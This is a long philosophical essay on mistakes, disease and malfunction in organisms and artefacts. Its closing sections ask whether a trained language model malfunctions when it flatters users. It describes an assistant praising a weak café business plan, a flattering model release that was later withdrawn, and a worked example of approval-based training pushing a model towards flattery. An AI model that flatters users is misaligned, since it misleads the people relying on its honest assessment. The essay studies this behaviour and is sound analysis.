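A broody hen will sit on a golf ball and try to hatch it. Hens cannot tell golf balls from eggs, so this hen is no more faulty than any other, but she has clearly got something wrong. *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2024) argues that biologists need a separate category for such cases. An organism makes a mistake if it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. Acting effectively means staying healthy, surviving, reproducing and generally flourishing as the kind of thing it is.

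They distinguish mistakes from malfunctions and from mere failures. Malfunctions involve inner damage, disease or breakdown. Mere failures, such as being crushed by an avalanche, happen to an organism without its doing anything. The categories overlap, since a colour-blind person who confuses two colours makes a mistake because of a malfunction in the eyes. Some mistakes are avoidable, as when a frog snaps too late at an insect and can do better next time. The hen's mistake is unavoidable because, as far as anyone knows, hens cannot learn the difference.

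Mistake theory lets a biologist criticise what an organism does without finding a defective part. The water flea's helmet, for example, would be a mistake if the extra effort of swimming with it made starvation more likely. But the theory depends heavily on the idea of flourishing, which Oderberg and colleagues treat as an objective standard that cannot be reduced to anything more basic. Someone who hoped evolutionary history would explain such standards may feel that this assumes what needed explaining.

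They also think that a polar bear left in the Sahara malfunctions, because its body can no longer control its temperature. For Garson, the bear would be sound but in the wrong place. The two descriptions may apply at different times. In Fagerberg's example of a fish out of water, the environment at first fails to supply what the fish's brain needs. The lack of oxygen soon damages the brain, and the damage remains even if someone puts the fish back. The bear could likewise begin with a mismatch and end with a dysfunction that would persist in the Arctic.

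### Disease as a chain of failures

Fagerberg returns to the dead cell and tries to explain why it isn't a disease without appealing to anyone's values. In her view, diseases are "domino dysfunctions", dysfunctions that cause problems for other parts of the body. If a faulty heart beats too slowly, the brain may get too little oxygen and the person may lose consciousness. If the vagus nerve, which helps to regulate the heart, is overactive, a healthy heart will respond by slowing down too much. Like the gosling with the fox, the heart is responding to a misleading signal, but this signal comes from inside the body.

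A dysfunction that has few or no harmful effects on other parts is trivial and is not a disease. Sometimes the part is a spare, like one cell among billions or one of two kidneys. Sometimes little else depends on it. A peacock with an unattractive tail may fail to attract a mate, but his heart and liver will be fine. Other parts can also take over the work. Surgeons treating a six-year-old boy for epilepsy removed his entire right occipital lobe and some of the temporal lobe, areas involved in recognising objects and faces. Before he was eleven, he had recovered almost all of his mental and perceptual abilities, including normal face recognition, because regions on the left side had taken over. The missing regions cannot do their job, but Fagerberg counts the loss as trivial because other parts of the brain no longer suffer from it.

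Fagerberg's theory handles the kidney donor well without relying on cultural attitudes toward having one kidney. It is less clear how many other parts a dysfunction must affect to count as a disease, since even a trivial one may affect a few. Most warts would presumably be trivial, even if dermatology textbooks classify them as diseases. Infertility is also difficult, and Fagerberg treats it as a borderline case. She argues that contraception doesn't cause disease because the rest of the body hardly depends on the reproductive system, but the same argument seems to apply to people who desperately want children and cannot have them. Because a disease has to start with a dysfunction, the anxious adult in Garson's example would not have a disease, however much she suffered.

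### A bearer, a norm and a harm

Anyone who calls a condition a disease should be able to say who or what has it. Boorse treats "you have a diseased lung" and "you have a lung disease" as the same statement, while Wakefield thinks a healthy person can have a diseased part. Who or what has the disease also affects which harms are relevant. Mary Mallon's infection killed other people, but Wakefield argues that only direct harm to her could have made it her disorder.

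The claim also needs a norm, a standard that the bearer fails to meet. The norm might be what is typical of the species, what selection favoured, or what the organism needs to flourish. These norms can give different results for the same animal, as they do for the polar bear, so a listener learns very little from the word "abnormal" by itself.

Boorse would say that a bearer and a norm are enough. They may be enough to classify a condition, but the mirror-image organs show that they don't give anyone a reason to treat it. To justify treatment, someone has to identify a harm and say by whose standards it is one. In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer defended the decision by arguing that homosexuality was not harmful, whether or not it involved a dysfunction. Wakefield's definition can accommodate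 this reasoning because it defines harm by social values, which had changed. But it also implies that, if there were a dysfunction, a more hostile society could have called the same people disordered and been right by its own standards. Fagerberg notes that there may be no dysfunction, since natural selection can favour a trait that helps a person's relatives have children.

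## Can a manufactured thing malfunction while doing its job?

The makers of a camera can say what it is for, whereas biologists have to work out what a heart is for. It can still be hard to tell whether a camera is malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues describe some Olympus film cameras that took good pictures but tended to overheat because of defects in the flash circuit, and could burn the user. These cameras did their job but were dangerous enough to need recalling. Whether they malfunctioned depends on what malfunction is, and before that on where a camera gets its function.

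### Plans for use

Karen Neander has the simplest view, that the designer's intention settles the function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the designer only has to believe or hope that the thing will have a certain effect and select it for that purpose. This view fits prototypes well. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), points out that many of the first jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition but were still jet engines. Millikan's account relies on a history of copying, so it is harder to apply to new inventions, which nobody has copied yet. She therefore adds another kind of function, which a device gets from its maker's intention.

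But intention alone seems to create functions too easily. If a woman bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe, Neander's view implies that the heel immediately acquires the function of hammering. Yet if the heel snaps, most people would say she has a broken shoe, not a malfunctioning hammer. Franssen argues that if a thing could malfunction at any task someone gave it, a sugar cube could be a malfunctioning aeroplane because it failed to fly him from Amsterdam to Dublin.

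In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) replace the bare intention with a use plan, a series of actions, including handling objects, that someone can take to reach a goal. The plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and ground coffee in the filter. Houkes and Vermaas think that designers mainly construct plans and communicate them to users. Designers may also have to describe a new object, if the plan needs one that does not exist yet. *Developing plans of use* aims to improve on the usual view of engineering, in which designers turn required functions into a description of a physical object.

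Houkes and Vermaas call their account of functions the ICE theory, for intention, causal role and evolution. In the coffee example, a person is justified in saying that the filter has the function of holding back the grounds, relative to the plan for making coffee, if and only if:

- she believes that the filter can hold back the grounds, and that the plan works partly because of this;
- she can justify these beliefs by some account of how the filter works or why people should trust it; and
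- she has passed the plan and the beliefs on to other people, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held these beliefs.

Houkes argues in *Knowledge of artefact functions* that users know what things are for mainly because others have told them, and that designers tell users how they ought to use a thing as well as how they can. The plan for using a thing also separates its function from everything else it does. A commuter's plan for getting to work relies on the car's ability to carry her, not on its noise or exhaust, so carrying people is a function of the car and polluting is not.

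One object can have different functions in different plans. Aspirin is a painkiller when someone takes an occasional high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner when someone at risk of blood clots takes a low dose every day. To avoid giving objects unlimited functions, Houkes and Vermaas give special status to proper use, which follows a plan that society has accepted, typically because recognised designers constructed it. They can then say that a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, although people use it to open paint cans.

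In their view, things can malfunction because proper use does not always work. Designers make mistakes, and a user who follows the accepted plan may not reach her goal. This covers a camera that takes no pictures. It does not obviously cover one that overheats and burns the photographer, since she can follow the instructions and still get the pictures she wanted.

### Failure to perform

Baker also ties an artefact's function to what people intend it to do. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, which she wrote for Houkes and Vermaas's special issue *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (2009), she proposes that an event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if:

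- it is a failure by the artefact to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible; and
- it happens when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, in conditions for which someone designed it.

Under these conditions, several kinds of failure do not count as malfunctions. A perpetual motion machine that stops has not malfunctioned, because no machine could keep going forever. An amulet that fails to bring misfortune on its owner's enemies has not malfunctioned either. The same is true of a car that has run out of petrol, since nobody designed it to run without any, and of a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old.

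Baker's conditions for a malfunction also exclude the hot camera. It takes the picture when the photographer presses the button, so it does not fail to perform, however badly it burns her. Baker offers the definition only as an initial attempt, so she may not have meant it to cover everything that can be wrong with a camera.

Baker lists defective design among the sources of malfunction and gives the example of the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tanks exploded when another car hit them. A tank is supposed to hold petrol, and a tank that explodes no longer does. But under the definition, a malfunction has to happen in conditions for which someone designed the tank. If the engineers never considered collisions, an explosion in a collision would not strictly be a malfunction, and careless designers would produce fewer malfunctions than careful ones. Baker could avoid this by including the conditions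 that the engineers should have designed for. That seems right, but it adds a standard that does not come from anyone's intentions.

### A reason not to use it

Franssen defines an artefact's malfunction by what a person has reason to do. To call something a malfunctioning drill, for example, is to say that it has certain features that give anyone who wants the result of drilling a reason not to use it as a drill.

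The mention of K-ing is necessary because a thing that is useless for one purpose may be useful for another. Someone who wants to iron a shirt has a reason not to use a burnt-out iron, but someone who needs a paperweight does not. The reason need not be conclusive, since a bank robber whose gun jams may still get the money by threatening people with it. Franssen also assumes that the user knows the plan for using the thing, has the necessary abilities, and is in suitable circumstances. These conditions matter because a twelve-year-old has a good reason not to drive to school even if the car is in perfect condition.

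The hot camera malfunctions by this definition, because someone who wants photographs has a reason not to take them with a camera that could burn her. The definition may be broader than Franssen intended. Later in the article, he describes malfunction in the usual sense as being completely unable to perform the function, and he doubts that it applies to types, because a maker could hardly sell a design if no copy of it worked. He once had a pair of nail scissors so bad that they were as good as useless, and he calls such things extremely poor nail scissors.

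Franssen's definition also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose an air conditioner cools its owner's bedroom and blows hot air through his neighbour's window. The owner may have a moral reason to switch it off, but if all he wants is a cool bedroom, nothing about the machine gives him a practical reason to. Franssen accepts this sort of result. He thinks users and designers share a moral responsibility not to endanger other people, but that this is separate from malfunction.

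In a later chapter, *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* (2013), Franssen adds that the reasons depend on the user's reasonable goals. This keeps a foolish wish from making a good product bad, but someone then has to decide which goals are reasonable.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues think that things can malfunction in two ways, and that philosophers have mostly discussed one of them. They say an artefact dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect from items of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually works, but it is less reliable than a normal one because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper that always leaves streaks is ineffective.

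Dysfunction depends on what a thing is capable of, so one failure is not enough to establish it. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can miss. By Baker's definition the miss seems to be a malfunction, whereas Floridi and colleagues would want to know whether the missile was capable of hitting. It also depends on what people can justifiably expect. A cheap dart gun does not dysfunction by being less accurate than a professional one. For the same reason, no pen dysfunctions if its whole model writes badly. (Floridi and colleagues go on to argue that software cannot dysfunction at all.)

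Misfunction can affect a single item or a whole type. A single item misfunctions if and only if using it produces specific side effects that give people a reason not to use it and that normal items of the same type do not produce. For example, a car may squeal horribly while carrying its driver safely to work. Normal cars of the same model don't squeal, so a part of this one, such as a slipping belt, is probably dysfunctioning, and a mechanic can repair it.

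No part of the floor-scorching oven has failed, so a mechanic cannot repair it by finding a faulty part. The oven type itself misfunctions, so the manufacturer has to recall the whole model.

To define type misfunction, Floridi and colleagues have to explain how the oven differs from an ordinary petrol car, which also has an undesirable effect in normal use. If every oven maker left out the heat shield, scorched floors would be normal, but the ovens would still have something wrong with them. So the difference can't be just that most cars pollute and most ovens don't scorch floors.

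Franssen's definition does not separate the two either. Exhaust fumes are a reason not to drive, if only a weak one, so every petrol car would count as malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues consider a stricter version, in which the reason has to be decisive. This version would count an oven that damages the kitchen as malfunctioning, since nobody would knowingly buy one, but not a car that pollutes, since millions of people knowingly buy those. However, it may also leave out the squealing car, because the noise may not be a decisive reason to leave the car at home, yet hardly anyone would say that nothing was wrong with it.

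They conclude that the difference is whether the effect is avoidable, as scorching and squealing are and the fumes of a petrol engine are not. Under their formal definition, a type of artefact misfunctions if and only if:

- using items of the type typically produces side effects of some specific kind;
- because of those side effects, people have a reason not to use items of the type; and
- in principle, there are other comparable types with the same function whose use does not have side effects of that kind.

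The petrol car and the oven are alike in the first two respects, so only the comparison with other types can distinguish them. The three accounts therefore differ on several of these examples.

| Example | Baker | Franssen | Floridi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A worn starter motor that sometimes fails | Malfunctions each time it fails | Malfunctioning | Dysfunctions |
| A pen whose whole model hardly writes | Malfunctions each time it fails | Malfunctioning by the definition, but he would probably call it poor | The design is bad, and no pen dysfunctions |
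| A camera that overheats but takes good pictures | No malfunction | Malfunctioning by the definition | Misfunctions |
| An oven model that scorches floors | No malfunction | Malfunctioning by the definition, though he doubts the word applies to types | The type misfunctions |
| A petrol car with no practical clean alternative | No malfunction | Malfunctioning by the definition | No misfunction |

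### When a better product appears

Suppose Anna bought a petrol car in 2005 and has kept it in perfect order. When she bought it, no clean car was as cheap or as easy to refuel, so its fumes were unavoidable and it did not misfunction. Once comparable clean cars are on sale and easy to charge, the fumes become avoidable and her car misfunctions, although no part of it has changed.

A thing can begin to misfunction without changing, because misfunction is partly a comparison. In the same way, the tallest building in a city loses that position when someone puts up a taller one. Floridi and colleagues would say instead that the evaluation stays the same, but people have begun to describe cars at a different level and so compare Anna's with a wider class of vehicles. The difference may only be in wording, since Anna gets a new answer either way.

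The answer is useful to Anna if she is deciding what to drive next year, because she can choose from whatever is on sale then. It would be unfair to use it to criticise the engineers who designed her car, because any criticism of them should be based on what they could reasonably have built at the time.

Floridi and colleagues describe avoidability in two different ways. In their discussion, an alternative has to be available "without extraordinary effort" and about as useful, but their formal definition requires only that one exist in principle. Engineers could have built a clean car in principle long before 2005, so under the formal definition Anna's car may have misfunctioned from the day she bought it. This result conflicts with their own conclusion about cars. The formal definition would also make misfunction very common, since engineers can usually imagine a design with one fewer drawback.

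The requirement about effort is more sensible, as long as "available" doesn't mean "already on sale". If it did, manufacturers could avoid the charge of misfunction by all making the same mistake. In the imaginary world where no oven has a heat shield, customers can't buy a better oven, but scorching is still avoidable because adding a shield would take a manufacturer no more than ordinary effort.

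### How similar does the alternative have to be?

A petrol lawnmower produces fumes, and a mains-powered one has a cable that people can trip over. Each type is an alternative that lacks the other's drawback. If they are otherwise comparable, the formal definition implies that both misfunction, even if nobody can make a mower without a drawback.

Floridi and colleagues discuss this difficulty using two generic types, X and Y. They reply that the proper comparison is with a design that produces neither side effect. A battery-powered mower might be one, since it has no cable and produces no fumes in the garden. If nobody could build such a mower, it would be more accurate to say that mowers involve a trade-off than that every mower on sale misfunctions. The definition would give this result if it required an alternative that was better overall, not just one without the particular side effect.

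Even the battery mower may be heavier or more expensive, or may stop halfway across a large lawn. A buyer with a small garden will think it comparable, but a professional gardener may not. Floridi and colleagues say only that the alternative must be comparable in utility. Utility depends on what people want from a mower, so there may be no single answer for all buyers.

The alternative must also have the same function, but a function can be described broadly or narrowly. If the function of a car is to get people from one place to another, then bicycles and trains are alternatives, and petrol cars compare badly with them. If the function is to drive long distances with a five-minute stop for fuel, petrol cars do much better. The frog raised a similar difficulty, because its eyes might be for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. A car's designers can at least say what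 they meant, but people can describe what they meant in more or less detail. Floridi and colleagues say that one has to fix a level of description before making the comparison. They are probably right, but a manufacturer who wants to avoid criticism will choose a narrow description, and a critic will choose a broad one.

### Describing the function in full

Someone might object that misfunction is unnecessary, because people want a camera that takes pictures without burning them. If that is the camera's full function, the hot camera fails to perform it, and the fault is an ordinary dysfunction. A different definition could allow the same result. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (2025), Toyoshima and Jansen say that a material artefact malfunctions if it does not perform its function in the way it is supposed to, and a camera is presumably supposed to take pictures without injuring anyone.

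Floridi and colleagues reply that a full description of the camera's function would never end, because the camera would also have to take pictures without smoking, smelling, making distracting noises, interfering with other appliances, and so on. They prefer to define the function as the good effect that people should get from using the camera, which is a picture. Not burning anyone is a constraint on how the camera should produce that effect.

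An objector could shorten the list by defining a camera's function as taking pictures without doing unreasonable harm. But someone would still have to decide which harms are unreasonable, which is the hard part, and would probably do so by asking whether the makers could have avoided them.

The full description would not always turn a misfunction into a dysfunction either. Suppose that an oven's function is to cook food without damaging the kitchen. Every oven of the faulty model damages the kitchen, so each performs as well as people can expect from that model, and none dysfunctions. To find the fault, one would have to compare the model with ovens in general. Floridi and colleagues allow this comparison, and a model that does badly in it could be said to dysfunction, but they use nearly the same comparison to define type misfunction. The separate word "misfunction" is still useful to an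 engineer, who can infer from it that the oven cooks, leave the heating element alone and look at the underside.

### Harm on purpose

When Floridi and colleagues introduce misfunction, they say that its bad effects are unintended, but their formal definition doesn't mention intention. This difference didn't matter for the camera or the oven, because nobody intended the burns to photographers or kitchen floors, but it does matter for a product whose makers set out to hook its users.

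Suppose a company designs a puzzle game so that people find it hard to stop playing. The puzzles are good, and many players lose sleep. The game does not misfunction in the informal sense, because the company intended them to play for too long, but it probably does under the formal definition. Playing it typically leads to lost sleep, which is a reason not to play, and the company could have made an equally good puzzle game that was easier to put down.

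The term "side effects" in the formal definition complicates this. Floridi and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "side-effect" for an unexpected result, and the lost sleep was expected. But they also think that people may come to regard car fumes as a misfunction, and engineers have always expected cars to produce fumes, so they cannot apply the footnote strictly. A side effect is better understood as any effect that is not part of the thing's function.

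The formal definition is therefore the better of the two. If bad effects had to be unintended to count as a misfunction, a manufacturer could avoid a misfunction just by intending the effects. Suppose the oven company left out the heat shield deliberately, to sell protective mats. The floors would be just as scorched, and it would be absurd if the company's motive made the oven less faulty.

The theory of use plans gives a better account of the oven's function than the designer's private intention does, because a plan has to reach the people who carry it out. The customer's instructions describe how to roast a chicken, and do not include burning her floor and then buying a mat. Relative to that plan, cooking is the oven's function and scorching the floor is a side effect. If the designer's private intention settled the function, a defender of the company could say that scorching floors had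 become one of the oven's functions, and this would be hard to deny. Similarly, the game's players received a plan for enjoying puzzles, which did not include staying awake until three in the morning.

### The maker's purpose and the user's

A maker sometimes shares one plan with one group and a different plan with another. Suppose a company designs a slot machine to keep players in their seats for as long as possible. It explains this to casino owners, who buy the machine because longer play brings in more money. It tells players that the machine offers an hour's fun. A player sits down with £20, meaning to stay for an hour, and leaves six hours later having lost £400.

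For the casino owner, the machine's function is to earn money by keeping people playing, and it did this very well. The long session was what he paid for, not a side effect, and a machine that kept people playing for only an hour would not be comparable because it would earn him less. For the player, the machine's function is to amuse her. Relative to that function, the other five hours and the other £380 are side effects and good reasons not to play. The company could have made a machine that was just as amusing but stopped when she reached a limit. The machine therefore misfunctions relative to her plan, though it works properly relative to his.

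The other accounts do not settle the disagreement. On Baker's account, the maker is right that the machine did not malfunction, because it performed its intended function. On Franssen's account, the player has a reason not to use the machine for an hour's amusement, but the owner has good reason to install it for profit. The player's goal is reasonable, and it would be hard to show that the owner's is not.

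One way to choose between them is to let the designers decide. Franssen takes design to determine function, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether use can determine it too. This has the advantage that a customer cannot create a fault just by wanting something unusual, such as a telephone that makes a good doorstop. But the player wanted only what the company had told her to expect.

Most users cannot inspect a product's insides, so they rely on what its designers and makers say it will do. Franssen thinks these predictions have the force of a promise, and that designers have a moral obligation to be justified in making them. If the company promised the player an hour's fun while designing the machine to keep her playing for six, it broke its word. She can then criticise the machine for not doing what the company publicly said it would, without appealing to a purpose that only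 she had in mind.

Her complaint would be weaker if the company were honest. Suppose it puts a notice on the machine saying that the design keeps people playing longer than they mean to, and that most of them lose more than they planned. She reads the notice, plays, and loses £400. The company has kept its promises to both her and the casino owner. To show that the machine misfunctioned, she would have to argue that the purpose of a slot machine is to amuse its players, whatever the people who build and buy it intend.

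## By what standard could a trained model malfunction?

The buttons on a slot machine can wear out, but according to Floridi and colleagues, a copy of a program, such as the one inside the machine, cannot malfunction. If this is true of software in general, the assistant that praised the café plan was not malfunctioning, and any fault must lie in how people designed or trained it.

### Can software malfunction?

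Floridi and colleagues imagine a program that is meant to multiply two whole numbers, but the programmer inadvertently wrote it to add them. Suppose a shop uses this program in its till, and a customer who buys three mugs at £4 each is charged £7. Floridi and colleagues deny that the program is malfunctioning, although most people would say it is. They think the code determines the function of every copy, so strictly, people should judge this program by whether it adds, which it does perfectly. The mistake is in the programmer's design.

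The argument relies on a definition of dysfunction that compares an item with others of its type. A worn starter motor is less reliable than other motors of the same model, but every copy of the till program charges £7, so no copy is less reliable than the rest. If someone scratched the disc that holds one copy, that copy might behave differently, but the hardware would be at fault. The error might also come from the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The fault would then be in the compiler, and the same argument would apply to the compiler's own copies.

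In their view, a single copy cannot misfunction either, because that would require normal copies that lack the bad side effect. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online included a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needed to start up. Several thousand computers would not start after their owners installed the update. Every copy of the update had the same conflicting file name, so there were no normal copies to compare it with.

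They do allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. Suppose one version of Microsoft Word restarts whenever someone types in English, switches to a right-to-left language, and indents the text. That version misfunctions if another word processor does the same job without restarting, or if someone could make one to the same requirements. But they doubt that this is genuine malfunction, since it always comes down to a mistake in the design or the specification.

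This conclusion contradicts Millikan, who held that anything with a function can be defective. It is less surprising in practice, because the shopkeeper who lost £5 on the mugs can still complain that the program does not meet its specification. Floridi and colleagues attribute the fault to the design rather than the copy, and hold the designer responsible for it.

De Haas and Houkes argue in *Can't Software Malfunction?* (2025) that blaming the designer for every such fault assumes that software engineers have complete control over a machine's behaviour, and that they control it through a self-contained piece of software. Neither assumption fits current practice, because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people and programs are involved in creating and running it. De Haas and Houkes conclude that performance can vary, often for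 the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

Suppose the till sends its prices to a payment program from another company. The payment program follows the German convention, in which a full stop separates thousands, so it reads 4.500 as four thousand five hundred. The same till works correctly in shops that use a different payment program. Each program does what its programmers wanted. Floridi and colleagues could say that the combination has a design error, but nobody designed the combination. A short notice about the article, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

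### Behaviour that nobody wrote

One part of Floridi and colleagues' argument is stronger for a trained model. Its copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so no copy is less reliable than another. The copies can still give different answers. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system then selects a word with a relatively high probability. If that selection involves chance, two people who submit the same café plan could get a flattering answer from one copy and a candid answer from another. Both copies were equally likely to give the candid answer, so the flattering one doesn't prove a dysfunction, just as a single miss doesn't prove one in an anti-aircraft missile.

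The claim that every fault is a design error is weaker for a trained model. In the till program, someone can point to the plus sign that should have been a multiplication sign, but a model contains no line of code that tells it to praise business plans. Its developers wrote a training procedure that adjusted billions of weights, and a tendency to praise business plans was one result. They chose the examples and the reward signals, so they are responsible for a good deal of this. But "design error" suggests that they designed the behaviour and got it wrong, when they may not have known about it until users complained.

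Developers also keep changing their models. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) treats retraining as part of what AI systems are. He argues that a retrained system is still the same one only if it performs the same technical task and meets the same criteria of trustworthiness at a compatible level. This makes it difficult to say that a system has gone wrong, because an update that made an assistant far less trustworthy would produce a different system. Davies similarly thought that a heart that cannot pump no longer belongs to the functional type.

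It seems more useful to treat each version as one item of a wider type, such as ChatGPT. Floridi and colleagues allow this, since they say a type can itself be an item of a higher type. Earlier versions can then serve as the basis for comparison, as the normal starter motors do, and an update that flatters people much more than earlier versions did will stand out. But an unusually honest version would stand out too, so the comparison still needs a standard for judging which difference is a fault and which is an improvement.

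### What the maker wanted

The standard could be what the system's designers wanted. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, calls an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. In his undemanding sense of "goal", a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. He counts its goals as matching its designers' if the designers are happy that it has them.

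This test can give different results at different times. OpenAI was happy enough with the flattering version of GPT-4o to release it, then began withdrawing it within days, although the model had not changed. A defender of the test could say that OpenAI would never have been happy with the model if it had understood it. That is probably true, but it changes the standard to what the makers would want if they knew everything relevant. People could argue about that for a long time, especially if flattery turned out to bring in customers.

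Dung also distinguishes a misaligned system from one that is not very good at its job. A chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is not misaligned if it is trying to win. The café answer could reflect a similar lack of skill if the assistant failed to notice that 300 customers a day is a lot for a village of 900 people. But the assistant might point out the problem immediately if the user said the plan was a competitor's, and leave it out when the plan is her own. In that case it has the ability, but something about the situation keeps the assistant from using it. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by flattery. It could still be a dysfunction, since a thing that can do its job but often doesn't is unreliable.

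An assistant built to exploit lonely people works very well, judged by what its makers wanted. Dung accepts this, and says that a system faithfully aligned with malicious designers might be extremely harmful. He treats the question of whose values an AI system should serve as a separate problem.

### What the maker published

A published specification is more definite than a developer's wish, and outsiders can read it. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy by default, so someone can fault the café answer without guessing what anyone at OpenAI intended. If the company later said it had wanted a flattering assistant all along, the document would be good evidence against that claim.

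This standard is still much harder to apply than the specification of an ordinary program. Another of Floridi and colleagues' examples is a program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120, so a program that returns 119 is clearly wrong. To decide whether an answer flatters a user, someone has to judge how good the user's plan is and how much praise it deserves. Two careful readers could disagree about a plan for a café in a slightly larger village.

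The specification also plays a different role in making a trained model than in making an ordinary program. The author of the factorial program works out a procedure that meets the specification and writes it in code. Nobody can turn "don't flatter people" into weights this way. Developers can use the specification to write examples, instruct raters and build reward signals, but then they have to test the model to find out what it learned.

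Under Floridi and colleagues' account, a model that breaks its specification is therefore badly designed, and none of its copies malfunctions. The model can still be defective if the specification is a standard it ought to meet. But it is not obvious that a model ought to meet whatever its maker publishes. The maker can revise the document, and a bad specification could require flattery. Floridi and colleagues say that people can also judge a specification by whether it fulfils the intention behind it. The standard is then the maker's intention again, which is vague.

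### What training favoured

The heart has the function of pumping, even without a specification, because pumping explains why hearts exist. Several philosophers think that a trained model can similarly get functions from its history. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* discusses the idea that a history of learning, as well as one of selection, can determine what something is supposed to do. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this idea to language models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model is doing. Arrangements of weights that reduce errors tend to survive training, much as traits that help animals reproduce tend to survive selection. In Goldstein and Levinstein's view, the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it did to reduce the loss.

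Training changes a model's weights in the direction of lower loss, whereas mutations in evolution are random. Goldstein and Levinstein call this difference crucial but argue that it does not matter here, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This is plausible, since pumping blood would have helped ancestral animals just as much if the mutations behind it had not been random.

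They are mainly interested in whether a model's internal states can represent things such as cats or positions in a board game. Representation requires some difference between representing the world correctly and representing it incorrectly. But if training creates functions, it also creates a standard by which a model could malfunction.

This standard could favour flattery. Suppose that people approve of honest answers about their plans 60 per cent of the time and flattering answers 75 per cent of the time. A model starts by giving each kind equally often. Its developers collect 500 answers of each kind, keep the ones that people approved of, and train the model to imitate those. They keep 300 honest answers and 375 flattering ones, so the next version flatters people about 56 per cent of the time (375 out of 675).

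Each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to honest answers by 75/60, or 1.25. After ten rounds the ratio is about 9.3 to 1, so the model flatters people about 90 per cent of the time, and overall approval rises from 67.5 per cent to about 73.5 per cent. Real training uses more complicated updates and many other signals, but a consistent difference in approval still pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen without the developers wanting a flattering model or the raters knowing that they are creating one.

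### Was flattery selected for?

The figures do not establish that flattery is now the model's function, because people may have liked some other feature of the flattering answers. Sober's toy let balls through its holes because they were small, and the small balls happened to be green. Similarly, if every flattering answer was also warm in tone and every honest one was rather cold, either the flattery or the warmth could have earned the extra approval.

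| Kind of answer | Approval if praise made the difference | Approval if warmth made the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering and warm | 75% | 75% |
| Honest and cold | 60% | 60% |
| Flattering and cold | 75% | 60% |
| Honest and warm | 60% | 75% |

The training data contained only the first two kinds of answer, so the data fit both explanations. Developers can find out which is right by writing answers of the other two kinds and asking people to rate them. Biologists can't run a similar test to find out what selection favoured in ancient frogs.

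If training rewarded answers for their praise, it selected for flattery, so flattery is the function the assistant's history gives it. The assistant was then working properly when it praised the café plan, and it malfunctions when it answers honestly, as it still does about 10 per cent of the time. This may apply the theory correctly, but it is a poor guide to what needs repair.

If training selected for warmth, flattery came along with it, just as the heart's thumping came along with its pumping. An assistant that is warm and flattering performs its function, and the flattery is a side effect rather than a dysfunction. The flattery could be a misfunction if developers could have built a comparable assistant that was warm without being flattering.

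The function might also be to win approval, since praise and warmth both helped only by winning it. A flattering answer then succeeds if the user likes it, as it did with the café owner, who pressed thumbs-up. If the user recognizes the flattery and presses thumbs-down, the answer fails but has not necessarily malfunctioned, just as a sperm cell can fail to reach an egg without malfunctioning.

So none of these readings implies that the assistant malfunctioned when it praised her plan. One could argue that people usually approve of answers because they are useful, so the model's function is to be useful, and the café answer was an error like the frog's attempt to eat a pellet. The comparison fails if training rewarded flattery directly, because flattering answers then helped shape the weights. Pellets never fed the frog's ancestors, so they don't help explain why frogs snap. The argument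 would be much stronger for a model whose raters had rewarded only honest, useful answers, and which began to flatter people in a situation its training never covered.

The parts of the model may also be working perfectly. Suppose that one group of weights registers how proud a user is of her plan, and that training preserved it because proud users approve of praise more often. This group malfunctions if it registers pride where there is none. In the café case, it correctly registered how proud the user was, so it did not malfunction.

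### What people use it for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that philosophers should not look for etiological functions in a model's training. These are functions that come from a thing's history, as selected-effect functions do. The paper names Coelho Mollo and Millière, along with Goldstein and Levinstein, among those who rely on them, and objects that AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for their own purposes. It proposes "deployment functions" instead, which are whatever people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

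Assigning functions to the parts of a model is harder, because nobody intended any particular group of weights to do anything. The philosopher Hurshman argues that engineers cannot give functions to parts they know nothing about. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because this contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. A group of weights can likewise have a function if it contributes to something people want from the whole system.

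This has a clear practical advantage over selected-effect functions. Researchers who study models' internals usually want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they care about the job a model has now. If a company deploys an assistant to assess business plans, the café answer is a failure even if it would have scored well in training.

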